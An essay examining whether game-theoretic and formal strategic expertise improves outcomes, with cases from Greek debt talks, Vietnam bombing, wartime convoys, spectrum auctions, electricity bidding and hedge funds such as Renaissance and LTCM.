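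The 90% accuracy figure goes back to the Central Intelligence Agency, which used a version of the model in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, who worked on it there, reported that its forecasts were right about 90% of the time, but that the agency's traditional analyses were right about as often. The model was more precise, hitting what Feder called the bull's-eye about twice as often. That is a real advantage, but the 90% is much less impressive if analysts without the model also achieved it, because then either most of the questions were fairly easy or the scoring was lenient. Green's participants, by contrast, faced questions on which students did barely better than chance.

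A further difficulty is that the specialists may be doing most of the work. This can be checked by replacing the simulated bargaining with a simple weighted average:

forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

If a ministry with influence 100 and salience 0.5 wants a tax of 20, and an industry with influence 50 and salience 1 wants 80, each has a weight of 50 (influence times salience), and the forecast is the weighted average, a tax of 50. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues compared this simple method with more elaborate models on about 160 disputed points in European legislation. It performed about as well as the best of those models and better than most of them. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita reported that a new version of his model beat its rivals in most of his own tests, which used European Union decisions that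 had already been made.

Bueno de Mesquita's method deserves to be taken seriously, mainly because it makes people write down who wants what and how badly. There is much weaker evidence that the game theory adds anything to that information. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he described game-theory models as accurate enough to have become a mainstay of high-stakes work. He also endorsed tournaments, in which rival methods forecast the same events, as the best way to judge such methods.

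### Predicting a decision and winning a conflict

Even a perfect forecast may not help the person who makes it. A Syrian official who correctly predicted in 1975 that Syria would back down could have saved his government some trouble by backing down earlier, but Syria would still have given way. Forecasting helps most when a player has several good options and doesn't know how the other side will respond to each. It helps little when a player has only one option and it is bad, and it is often unnecessary when a player has overwhelming force.

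A forecaster also has to persuade the decision-maker. In 1999 New Zealand was about to split up its state-owned electricity generator, and executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, acted out how the new companies would behave. According to Green, the result was so far from what the executives believed that they ignored it. Contact then turned to game theory and found it unhelpful. One of its managers said that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had cost the company money.

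Ariel Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, doubts that his subject helps people win anything. He has said that he has never seen a game theorist use the theory to give more useful advice than a layman could. He compares game theory to logic, which is worth studying even though nobody expects logicians to run their lives better than other people. In *Economic Fables* (2012) he likens economic models to fables, which can change how someone sees a situation but don't provide instructions.

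Green's results fit this view well, at least for disputes among a few parties who know one another. Auctions are an exception, because governments and bidders have paid game theorists for advice, with good reason. Yet Green quotes Robert Wilson of Stanford, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on auctions, making a point much like Rubinstein's: "Game theory does not offer any specific answers to any specific situation." Wilson thought it helped people see what to take into account.

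The two men's views are easier to reconcile than they look. An auctioneer writes the rules, so the options are known, and most bidders want to get the goods cheaply. The theorist can then concentrate on analysing strategy, which theorists are good at. In a strike or a border dispute, nobody writes the rules, and the parties may care about pride, precedent or the next election as much as money.

### A game theorist at the finance ministry

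Yanis Varoufakis is a rare example of an academic game theorist who bargained for a country. He had taught economics in Britain, Australia, Greece and the United States and had co-written a rather critical textbook on game theory. In January 2015 the left-wing party Syriza won the Greek election, and its leader, Alexis Tsipras, made him finance minister. Greece owed more than €300 billion, close to 180% of its annual output, mostly to other European governments and institutions. Varoufakis wanted to exchange part of the debt for bonds whose repayments would depend on economic growth. He also wanted permission to run much smaller budget surpluses than the existing bailout programme required.

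Journalists immediately described the talks as a game of chicken, in which Greece would threaten to leave the euro and wait for its creditors to give in. Varoufakis denied this in a New York Times article that February, writing that his background in game theory had convinced him it would be "pure folly" to treat the talks as a contest of bluffs. He explained that game theory takes the players' motives as given, whereas he was trying to change them.

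A little arithmetic shows why bluffing would have been difficult. Let p be the chance that Greece would really default and leave if the creditors refused its demands, C the damage this would do to the creditors, and D the cost to them of giving way. The creditors do better by giving way only if

p × C > D.

If they put p at 20%, the damage from a Greek exit would have to be more than five times the cost of concessions.

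All three numbers had moved against Greece. C was smaller than in 2012, because private banks had got rid of most of their Greek debt, the euro countries had set up a permanent rescue fund, and the European Central Bank was about to start buying government bonds on a huge scale. D was large because the governments of Spain, Portugal and Ireland had imposed painful cuts on their own voters and did not want Syriza rewarded for refusing to do the same. And p looked low, because Tsipras had promised to keep the euro and polls showed that a large majority of Greeks wanted to keep it too.

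Delay also hurt Greece much more than its creditors. Frightened savers were withdrawing money from Greek banks, which survived on emergency loans that the European Central Bank could limit. In February the two sides extended the old bailout by four months, but the talks then made no progress. At the end of June Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. The central bank refused to increase the emergency loans, the government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day, and Greece missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund. On 5 July 61% of voters rejected the terms. Varoufakis resigned the next morning. A week later Tsipras accepted a new programme of up to €86 billion, on conditions that many Greeks found harsher than those they had rejected.

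Greece had to raise sales taxes and start cutting pension costs within days. It also had to place state assets with a target value of €50 billion in a fund, largely for privatisation. The creditors ruled out any reduction in the face value of the debt. But the budget targets were looser. The surplus required in 2016, before interest, fell from 4.5% of output under the old programme to 0.5% under the new one, with a target of 3.5% by 2018. Varoufakis's opponents can argue that the economy was by then too weak to meet stricter targets, partly because the banks had been closed.

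Varoufakis's critics say he bluffed and the creditors called the bluff. In his memoir, *Adults in the Room* (2017), he says he had a real deterrent. He could write down Greek bonds that the European Central Bank held, which would put its new bond-buying programme in legal danger. He also planned a parallel payment system to keep the economy going if the banks closed. He insists he wasn't bluffing, because he preferred default to another bailout on the old terms. But the decision wasn't his alone. After the banks closed, he urged his colleagues to retaliate, and he told the *New Statesman* that he was in a minority of two out of six.

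The two accounts partly agree. Thomas Schelling, whose ideas about threats influenced American strategy in Vietnam, taught that a threat works only if the other side believes it. The creditors didn't believe that Tsipras, the prime minister, would act, and they were right. Varoufakis's sincerity didn't matter much if Tsipras had other preferences.

Other people think Greece's bargaining position was too weak for anyone to win. In March 2013, Cyprus's parliament rejected the terms of a bailout, the European Central Bank threatened to cut off emergency loans to the country's banks, and the government accepted a deal within a week. Cyprus was led by a lawyer, not a game theorist, and it gave way under the same pressure much faster than Greece did. Varoufakis's expertise therefore probably neither caused Greece's defeat nor came close to preventing it.

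Personality may also have played a part. Several finance ministers complained that Varoufakis lectured them, and he complained that they met his economic arguments with blank stares. In April, after a particularly bad meeting, Tsipras reorganised the negotiating team and reduced Varoufakis's role in it. A different minister might have kept more goodwill, but Euclid Tsakalotos, the quieter economist who replaced him in July, signed much the same kind of programme that Varoufakis had refused.

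If Varoufakis made a strategic mistake, by his own account it was misjudging his closest ally, Tsipras. He thought they had agreed to use the deterrent if the creditors forced the banks to close, but when the creditors did so, he found that Tsipras was unwilling to take the risk.

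## Do strategic theorists and high-scoring soldiers win wars?

The Vietnam war tested Thomas Schelling's ideas about threats far more seriously than the Greek debt talks did. Schelling, a Harvard economist who shared a Nobel prize in 2005 for his work on conflict and cooperation, treated war as a violent form of bargaining. He distinguished threats meant to keep an opponent from doing something (deterrence) from threats meant to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw (which he called compellence). Either kind works best if nobody has to carry it out. A government that does use force can start with a little and hold the rest back as a threat.

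American bombing of North Vietnam looked much like an application of this theory. Its main aim was to make the communist government in Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam.

### What Schelling advised

Schelling's link to the policy was John McNaughton, a friend from their time administering American aid in Paris. According to *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006), Schelling turned down a job at the Pentagon, recommended McNaughton and promised to advise him. McNaughton became one of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam, and he asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send the right message.

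Fred Kaplan's book *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), on which Sent relies, describes their conversation. They looked for a demand that Hanoi would obey, that the Americans could check, and that Hanoi could not simply go back on once the bombing stopped, but they failed to find one. Schelling advised that the bombing should last no more than a few weeks, because if it hadn't worked by then it never would.

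The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965 with a raid on a single ammunition depot. The raids became more frequent over the following weeks and moved north towards Hanoi. They continued, with several pauses, until November 1968. President Johnson's government therefore used gradual pressure, as Schelling's theory suggested, but ignored his time limit.

Historians disagree about how much Schelling mattered. Kaplan wrote in Slate in 2005 that Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept". The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) thought another critic had exaggerated Schelling's contribution. Daniel Ellsberg was better placed to judge, because he had been Schelling's student and took part in the escalation as an official. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had consciously applied the theory.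 Two influential advisers had proposed coercing the North as early as 1961, and Ellsberg thought Schelling had put into general terms what people in Washington already believed.

Johnson also had his own reasons to go slowly. He feared that heavy bombing would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war and draw attention away from his social programmes (*The Air Wars in Vietnam*, 2024). Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, found that officials talked most like the theorists when a step required sacrifice or risk, because sending a signal let them put off a harder decision. They probably used Schelling's theory to describe what they were already inclined to do.

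### Why Hanoi did not give way

Ellsberg nevertheless called the bombing a fair test of the theory, and his own work on threats helps explain the failure. Like Greece's creditors, Hanoi had to weigh what it would lose by giving way against the threatened damage and the chance that the damage would happen. If a government would lose as much by giving way as it would from the punishment, it has no reason to yield, even if the punishment is certain.

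In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had little to lose by giving way compared with the threatened punishment. It could ship its missiles home without endangering its own survival, while a war over them might have turned nuclear. In the Vietnam War, giving way would have meant Hanoi abandoning its aim of uniting the country, while the Americans were threatening an economy with one steel mill and one cement factory. Many American officials thought Hanoi's stakes, like the Soviet Union's, were less than vital, but Ellsberg says they were mistaken. They misjudged the payoffs, as did the game theorists Green tested.

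Bombing couldn't cut off the insurgency's supplies either. Communist forces in the South fought so rarely that in 1967 they needed only about 34 tons a day from outside, according to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*. North Vietnam was importing about 5,700 tons a day. The bombers destroyed 65% of its oil storage and 59% of its power plants, but its national output rose every year of the campaign because China and the Soviet Union increased their aid. The United States lost 921 aircraft, and the bombs killed an estimated 52,000 civilians.

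Some historians blame the limits that Johnson placed on the bombing, and Kort (2017) sets out their case in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*. They argue that North Vietnam made few of its own weapons, so mining its ports and cutting the railways from China might have crippled its war effort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had warned McNamara in January 1964 that gradual pressure could not succeed. But in 1967 Pentagon analysts estimated that even with unrestricted bombing and mined harbours, the North could still import 7,200 tons a day, more than it was importing at the time. The historians' case is stronger for the later years of the war, when large northern units with heavy weapons needed far more supplies.

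### The SIGMA war games

Officials had a better forecast available before the bombing started. The *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game in April 1964 in which the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency had three teams of about 15 people act out an escalating war in Vietnam. The players were soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers. In Green's experiments, students using the same method, role-play forecasting, outperformed game theorists. A second game followed in late summer.

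The games went badly for the American side. War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, quotes the director's 1964 comment that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" the South could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its pressure. The April report also warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. According to the Hoover Institution, which holds records of the games, they projected that the bombing would fail and a long, costly war would follow.

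People remember the war games that came true, so these accounts call for some caution. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reported the second game in the Los Angeles Times 21 years later, using the account of the official who ran it. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing began and American marines landed, which must owe something to luck. But the director made his remark about punishment before the bombing began.

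The players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who went on to support the bombing. There is little evidence that the games changed policy. Ellsberg suggests that such warnings had little effect because of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs had insisted that anything short of a large attack on Cuba would fail, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had put the odds against a blockade at a hundred to one. Kennedy chose the blockade and the Soviet Union backed down. Two years later, officials who remembered this had grounds to distrust experts who told them that limited pressure would not work, but they drew too broad a lesson from one success.

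### Von Neumann's committees

Schelling's influence depended on officials who wanted his advice. In 1970 he and other Harvard scholars resigned as government consultants to protest the invasion of Cambodia, and he lost his access to classified information. His ideas lasted longer, and *Contra Schelling*, a recent critique, describes them as embedded in Washington's strategic common sense.

John von Neumann held more formal authority. He had proved the founding theorem of game theory in 1928 and co-written the book that established the subject in 1944. During the Second World War he helped design the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium bomb. In 1953 he became chairman of a US Air Force committee on long-range missiles. The committee saw that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry, and so powerful that the missile could miss by two or three miles and still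 destroy its target. In February 1954 it recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement of 1,500 feet and speeding up work on the Atlas missile. The government soon made Atlas a top priority, and the first missiles went on alert in 1959. From 1955 von Neumann also sat on the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme.

He had real power, since he helped direct a large share of the military budget. But he gained it mainly through physics, engineering and skill at working with officials, and game theory played little part. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower followed his strategic advice, which around 1950 was to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. They were very probably right, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

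### How large should a convoy be?

Scientists had more success with a narrower problem, protecting merchant ships from German submarines. These ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by a few warships, and the Royal Navy preferred small convoys. The physicist Patrick Blackett led the navy's operational research (the use of scientific methods to improve military operations). He studied past crossings and found that large convoys lost about as many ships as small ones, so each ship was safer in a large convoy.

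American analysts found the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from the US Navy's study of the submarine war, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table shows the losses divided by the midpoint of each size range.

| Ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share of ships sunk |
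|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so extra protection can't explain the difference. Geometry explains part of it. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from the side, could pass through only three or four columns of ships. If each ship was 140 yards long and took up 800 yards of its column, a torpedo had a 140/800 chance of hitting something in each column, or 17.5%. Its chance of a hit in three columns was

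1 − (1 − 0.175)³ ≈ 0.44.

Adding a tenth column on the far side made no difference to that torpedo.

Large convoys were also harder to find than the same ships sailing separately. A submarine could detect a convoy of n ships from further away than a single ship, and the analysts assumed that the range grew with the cube root of n. But the submarine then had only one target to find instead of n, so the number of contacts fell in proportion to

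n^(1/3) ÷ n = n^(−2/3).

For 30 ships, this comes to about one-tenth. The analysts estimated that escorts halved a submarine's chance of reaching a firing position, but that each salvo fired at a convoy sank about twice as many ships as one fired at a ship sailing alone. These effects cancel out, so the loss rate in convoy should still have been about one-tenth of the rate for ships sailing alone. In early 1942, monthly losses in American waters were 4% in convoy and 20% for ships sailing alone, so the convoy rate was one-fifth of the other. The analysts thought the Germans had narrowed the difference by calling in other submarines once one had found a convoy.

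Merging convoys also allowed their escorts to work together. A port that sends out ten merchant ships and one escort a day could instead send 30 ships with three escorts every three days, or 90 ships with nine escorts every nine days. The analysts estimated that, with the same total hours of air cover, a ship in the larger convoy would face about a tenth of the risk. But ships had to wait in port for convoys to form and then sail at the speed of the slowest ship. In a sample of American coastal shipping, they found that convoys carried only 69% of the cargo that the same ships could have carried alone. At the loss rates of early 1942, convoys would deliver more cargo in total only if the war lasted longer than six or seven months.

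Blackett knew he was asking the navy to reverse its doctrine. Before recommending larger convoys, he asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. The navy took his advice and losses fell sharply, according to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League. Larger convoys don't explain the whole fall, because the Allies also gained more aircraft, better radar and more escorts in 1943. In the American data on convoys that submarines had found, air cover alone was associated with a fall from 1.75 to 0.60 ships torpedoed per day.

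This problem suited scientists partly because ships crossed the Atlantic every week, so Blackett could compare many crossings. Sunk ships were also easy to count, and the navy's aim was to save ships. In Vietnam, by contrast, American commanders judged the bombing partly by the number of flights. Some sent out aircraft with less than a full load of bombs to raise the total, and one pilot had orders to attack a heavily defended bridge with only his cannon.

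The advantage of large convoys also depended partly on the Germans not changing their tactics. German captains usually tried to slip inside a convoy and pick their targets. They could have fired salvoes of torpedoes from a distance, a method better suited to attacking large, dense convoys. British analysts worried about this at the time. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, used a simulation to check the analysts' studies.

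Blackett also needed commanders who would listen. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had forecast how many German homes British bombers could destroy. In 1942 Blackett and the scientist Henry Tizard criticised the forecast, which Blackett thought was about six times too high. A survey after the war suggested that even Blackett's estimate was too high. But Churchill trusted Lindemann, and the bombing went ahead.

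### Do high-scoring soldiers perform better?

The evidence on ordinary soldiers is much better than the evidence on strategic theorists, because many more people have taken military aptitude tests than have advised a defence minister. The American military ranks recruits with the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers vocabulary, reading and mathematics. In 1986 Barry Scribner and colleagues compared the scores of American tank crews with their results on a firing range. They estimated that replacing a gunner from roughly the 20th percentile with one slightly above average improved performance by about a third.

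Later tests found similar effects in other jobs. In 1992 RAND, a military research organisation, reported on teams of three soldiers setting up a communications system. Teams whose average score was around the 57th percentile had a 63% chance of succeeding, compared with 47% for teams around the 40th. The team's average predicted success better than the score of its best or worst member. When the army formed 120 tank commanders and drivers into new crews according to their scores, the abilities of both men were clearly related to how well the crew fought, on the ground and in a simulator. War on the Rocks mentions comparable results for operators of Patriot air-defence missiles.

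These are large effects for a written test. In the tasks studied, as in the test, the soldier knows the goal and can quickly see whether he has reached it. A firing range doesn't include an enemy who can move his army into the jungle or wait for American voters to tire of the war. An army with better gunners should win more tank battles, other things being equal, but the studies don't measure whether its government has chosen a war it can win.

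### Officers, promotion and victory

Officers' success is usually measured by promotion, which depends on the judgement of other officers. According to another War on the Rocks article, people have "assumed (and occasionally shown)" since the First World War that officers with higher intelligence scores do better in training and service. But in a 2015 study of West Point graduates in the American army, Everett Spain and colleagues found that officers who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability had 29% lower odds of early promotion to major and 32% lower odds of selection to command a battalion.

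This doesn't show that intelligence makes officers worse at their jobs. Officers in the study didn't have to win a battle to be promoted, and all of them had got into a selective academy, so the study compared bright people with one another. Many able officers also leave for civilian careers before the army considers them for battalion command, and those who stay may differ in ambition or interests. Selection boards may undervalue intelligence, or they may value other qualities that happened to be less common among the high scorers.

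The evidence on whether generals with higher marks win more often is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. George McClellan graduated second in his class of 59 at West Point, and Abraham Lincoln removed him from command in the American Civil War for moving too slowly. Ulysses Grant came 21st out of 39 and won the war. But Robert E. Lee, who had also graduated second, drove McClellan back from Richmond in 1862, and Grant had nearly twice as many men as Lee when he attacked him two years later. A fair test would need the academic records of many generals on both sides, including those who lost and those who never received an important command, and would adjust for the size and equipment of their armies.

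Rosen considers intellectual ability necessary in war "but in some ways secondary", because commanders often know the solution but are afraid to stake soldiers' lives on it. Vietnam offers some support for this. In 1962, American advisers complained that the South Vietnamese army relied on large, elaborate operations that the guerrillas could easily avoid, seldom patrolled at night and misused air power. A White House aide passed their criticisms on to President Kennedy. Five or six years later, critics made the same complaint about the American army's large operations.

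## When does strategic analysis pay in business and finance?

Game theorists have done much better in auctions than in wars. Since 1994 the American government has sold radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile phones use, in auctions that academic economists helped to design. Bidding is open on all the licences at once and continues in rounds until nobody will bid higher on any of them. *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (Bulow, Levin and Milgrom, 2009) describes how a newcomer paid about a third less than its established rivals for comparable licences in 2006.

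### Two ways to go wrong in an auction

Suppose a company values one licence at $200 million and another at $100 million, but has only $150 million to spend. If it bids on both, it may win the less valuable one for $60 million and then see the other sell for $110 million, $20 million more than it has left. It makes $40 million and misses a profit of $90 million. If it bids only on the more valuable licence, it gives up the chance of getting both at low prices.

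A company that needs several licences faces a worse problem, which economists call the exposure problem. Suppose licences A and B are worth $10 million together and nothing separately. The company buys B for $4 million, expecting A to cost about $5 million. If the price of A then climbs to $9 million, the company should still buy it. It would lose $3 million overall, but stopping would lose the whole $4 million.

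The company's expected profit therefore depends on which licence sells first:

| How the licences sell | Company's best plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| B first | Bid for B up to $5 million | $2.08 million |
| A first | Bid for A up to $7 million | $2.45 million |
| Together, with the company controlling the pace | Give up both if A reaches $6 million and B reaches $2 million | $2.53 million |

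If B sells first, the company knows A will cost another $5 million on average, so B is worth 10 − 5 = $5 million to it. Selling A first is better because A's price is harder to predict, and the company learns it before spending anything. A bidder in this position should try to make the most uncertain prices rise first.

### How SpectrumCo saved a billion dollars

In 2006, SpectrumCo, a group of cable television companies, wanted to buy enough spectrum licences to start a national mobile network. The auction offered a few large regional licences and hundreds of small ones. Early bidding concentrated on the regional licences, and their prices per person covered rose at the same rate everywhere. But the Northeast and the West were certain to cost far more than the interior in the end. SpectrumCo could have won the Mississippi Valley and then been unable to afford New York or Los Angeles.

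In round 9 it doubled the prices of the Northeast and West licences with a single set of bids. A rival group of satellite television companies then had about two hours to decide whether to commit hundreds of millions of dollars more. The group used a waiver to gain time, then left the auction.

SpectrumCo's advisers also forecast prices in an unusual way, by adding up every bid in each round, including those that other bidders were about to beat. If companies arrive with fixed budgets and move their money from licence to licence, this total approaches the sum of their budgets long before prices stop rising. The total peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, and the sale raised $13.9 billion after 161 rounds.

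By that Wednesday, bids on the regional licences had reached $7.6 billion. That left about $6.6 billion of the forecast total for the smaller licences, which included more bandwidth than the regional ones, so they were likely to be cheap. SpectrumCo had moved its bidding to them the day before, the only major bidder to do so. It paid $2.38 billion for licences covering 91% of the population. At the average price that four large established companies paid, the same spectrum would have cost over $1.1 billion more.

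Bulow and his co-authors advised SpectrumCo, so they had a reason to present the result favourably, though they say luck contributed. Their comparison also includes MetroPCS, which bought mainly in dense cities, where spectrum costs more. Without MetroPCS, the saving is smaller but still about $1.0 billion. A more serious objection is that companies in these auctions regularly hire experts. One client's success shows that good advice can be worth a billion dollars, but it doesn't show how much the average client gains.

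Using total bids to forecast an auction's revenue has a mixed record too. In eight of the ten auctions that Bulow and colleagues tabulated, total bids reached 90% of the final revenue while prices still added up to less than half of it. But in a 2008 auction, total bids peaked at $25.6 billion and the sale raised only $19.6 billion. Much of the gap came from Google, which had bid $4.7 billion mainly to trigger a rule requiring the winner to open its network to outside devices and software. Google stopped bidding once it had secured the rule. Like the game theorists in Green's experiments, a forecaster who assumed that every bidder wanted to spend its budget on spectrum would have misread one party's goal.

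SpectrumCo never built its national network, but the cable companies made a good profit on the licences. In 2011 they agreed to sell most of them to Verizon, one of the rivals they had outbid, for $3.6 billion.

### How many steps ahead do firms think?

Two studies of ordinary firms avoid the problem of relying on one success. Both measure how many steps a firm reasons about its rivals. Suppose a city has room for two new telephone companies, and ten are considering it. A company that reasons zero steps ignores the others and enters because the city is rich. A company that reasons one step assumes the other nine all think this way, and stays out. A company that reasons two steps expects a mixture of the two kinds, and enters if it thinks enough of the others will stay away. Each company assumes its rivals reason less deeply than it does. A company that reasons many steps comes close to predicting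 what the others will do, as long as few of them reason as deeply.

Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, applied this idea to American local telephone service, which Congress opened to competition in 1996. They looked at where 96 new companies chose to operate in 1998 among 234 medium-sized cities. Companies tended to enter cities with fewer competitors if their chief executives had more experience, had a degree in economics or business, or had attended a highly selective college. On average, the companies reasoned roughly 2.6 steps, and individual estimates ranged from 2.0 to 3.4.

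More than half of the companies had disappeared by 2002. Each additional step of reasoning went with a 35-percentage-point higher chance of survival, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 70 points. Estimated reasoning accounted for only 5% of the variation in survival, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Among the survivors, companies with higher reasoning estimates had more revenue, but this link became too uncertain to rely on once Goldfarb and Xiao allowed for company age and size.

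Goldfarb and Xiao estimated each company's steps of reasoning from its age, its ownership and its chief executive's background, rather than by testing executives. They used the weights that best explained where companies entered in 1998. They acknowledge that experience might help a company survive for reasons other than predicting rivals, such as knowing whom to hire, and that companies that hire experienced executives may be better in other ways. But among companies that had entered a city, those with experienced and well-educated executives were no more likely to survive, which suggests that such executives helped mainly by choosing where to compete. By 2002 the average estimate had risen to 4.35 steps and executives' backgrounds no longer predicted it well, so any advantage may have been mostly limited to the industry's first years.

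Researchers can measure strategic mistakes more directly in electricity markets, because they can find out what it costs to run a power station. In Texas, generating companies sold most of their power under contracts, and an hourly auction adjusted output to match demand. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues studied 99 of these auctions, held from August 2002 to January 2003, in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019). They knew each company's costs and its rivals' bids, so they could calculate which bids would have earned the company the most.

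Only the largest company, Reliant, earned more than half of the profit it could have made. In one auction, a small company had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity but offered only 35, at high prices. The grid operator published bids after two days, so any company could have calculated and submitted the best reply to the bids from three days earlier. Doing so would have raised the profits of every company except Reliant. Ideal bidding would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the auction except to meet existing contracts.

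Hortaçsu and his co-authors estimated that the smallest company had about a 50% chance of reasoning zero steps and a 35% chance of reasoning one. Larger companies reasoned further. When a nuclear plant shut down for two months in the autumn of 2002, the remaining generators could profit by asking for higher prices. The three largest companies changed their bids accordingly, but the three smallest responded only to changes in their own costs.

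The economist Ariel Pakes (2017), commenting on an early version of the work in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, noted that it required detailed assumptions that nobody had tested before. These assumptions matter for the number of steps, but much less for the finding that companies gave up millions of dollars, which comes from comparing actual bids with actual costs.

The large companies were probably large already and could therefore afford expertise, rather than having grown through clever bidding. Several had inherited their power stations from old regulated monopolies. In interviews, Hortaçsu and colleagues learned that larger companies had trading floors, custom software and several employees with doctorates, while smaller companies mostly relied on people who knew how to run a power plant. Companies whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance also reasoned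 further, and accounting for those degrees weakened the link between company size and depth of reasoning.

Poor bidders could survive for a long time in this market because the auction handled only 2–5% of the power. Only one of the companies in the study had been sold by 2005. Hortaçsu and his co-authors found hardly any learning during the six months they studied. An earlier paper by Hortaçsu and Puller, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* (2005), however, found that small companies' bids moved closer to the ideal over time.

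Deeper reasoning also brought diminishing benefits. In the model, a company that reasoned four steps bid almost exactly like one that reasoned five. The higher a company's level of reasoning already was, the less its profits rose when it moved up to the level of a larger competitor. Once a company has found the best bid given its costs and its rivals' behavior, further reasoning can't increase its profits.

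### Renaissance and Long-Term Capital Management

Renaissance Technologies is a striking example of formal expertise making money in financial markets. Its founder, Jim Simons, was a distinguished geometer and former codebreaker who left academic life to trade. The firm hired mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, usually with no background in finance, to search price data for patterns. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019).

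Luck can't plausibly explain three decades of such returns. Yet the fund's advantage on any single trade was tiny. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who later helped run the firm, as saying "we're right 50.75 percent of the time". Medallion made a huge number of trades and held most positions only briefly, so a small advantage made a losing year very unlikely.

The fund's success didn't grow with its size, because large orders move prices against the trader. Renaissance therefore kept Medallion to around $10 billion for many years and eventually paid out all the outside investors. With the same computers and many of the same people, it also ran much larger, slower-trading funds that were open to outsiders. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the best known of these other funds lost about a fifth.

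Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had at least as much formal expertise. John Meriwether, who had led a very profitable group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on pricing options. The fund earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

One of LTCM's typical trades involved two nearly identical American government bonds. The newest 30-year bond usually costs slightly more than one issued a few months earlier, because it is easier to trade. LTCM bought the older bond, borrowed and sold the newer one, and waited for the prices to converge. The profit didn't depend on whether bond prices in general rose or fell. But the gap was so small that the trade was worthwhile only with a great deal of borrowed money. At the start of 1998 the fund had about $4.7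 billion of capital and had borrowed more than $120 billion.

Borrowing multiplies losses as well as gains:

loss as a share of capital = (assets ÷ capital) × percentage fall in assets

A fund with $4 billion of capital and $96 billion of borrowed money holds $100 billion of assets, 25 times its capital. If the assets fall by 2%, the fund loses $2 billion, or half its capital. It now has $98 billion of assets and $2 billion of capital, so its assets are 49 times its capital. To get back to 25 times, it would have to sell $48 billion of assets, nearly half of its holdings.

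In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors everywhere wanted the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to close grew wider. Banks and other funds that had copied many of its trades needed to sell at the same time. Their selling widened the gaps further, which caused new losses and more selling. LTCM lost 44% of its capital that month.

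LTCM's investors couldn't withdraw their money at short notice, but its lenders and trading partners could demand more collateral for what it owed them. No one would provide new capital on terms the fund's own partners could accept. When news of its losses spread, other traders could guess what it would have to sell. In late September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue in which 14 banks put in $3.6 billion and took a 90% stake in the fund. According to Roger Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* (2000), a dollar that an outside investor put in at the start had grown to $2.85 by April 1998 but was worth 23 cents five months later.

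The banks later got their money back with a modest profit because many of the gaps eventually closed, so the partners had been largely right about what the bonds were worth. But they had underestimated how many other traders held the same positions and misjudged how those traders would behave in a panic. This was a failure of strategic reasoning, and the partners' formal expertise was mostly in pricing.

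Renaissance also borrowed heavily and was exposed to crowded trades. In August 2007, its Medallion fund was among many funds with similar computer models that lost heavily within a few days. Simons reduced Medallion's positions, and the fund finished the year with a large profit. He could reduce them quickly partly because Medallion held thousands of small positions, whereas LTCM's were too large to sell without moving the market.

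### Do investors with high test scores earn more?

Evidence on a much larger group of investors comes from Finland, where nearly every young man takes an intelligence test for military service. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2012), in *IQ, trading behavior, and performance*, matched two decades of these scores to records of share trades. High scorers were better at choosing which shares to buy and when. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen (CBS News, *Being smarter means a better investing experience*).

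Test scores also predict who enters the market. The Finnish test sorts men into nine bands, and Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009) found in *IQ and Stock Market Participation* that the likelihood of owning shares rose with each band. The link held even among the richest tenth of the population, so differences in wealth don't fully explain it. The researchers also used data on siblings to check that family background didn't explain it.

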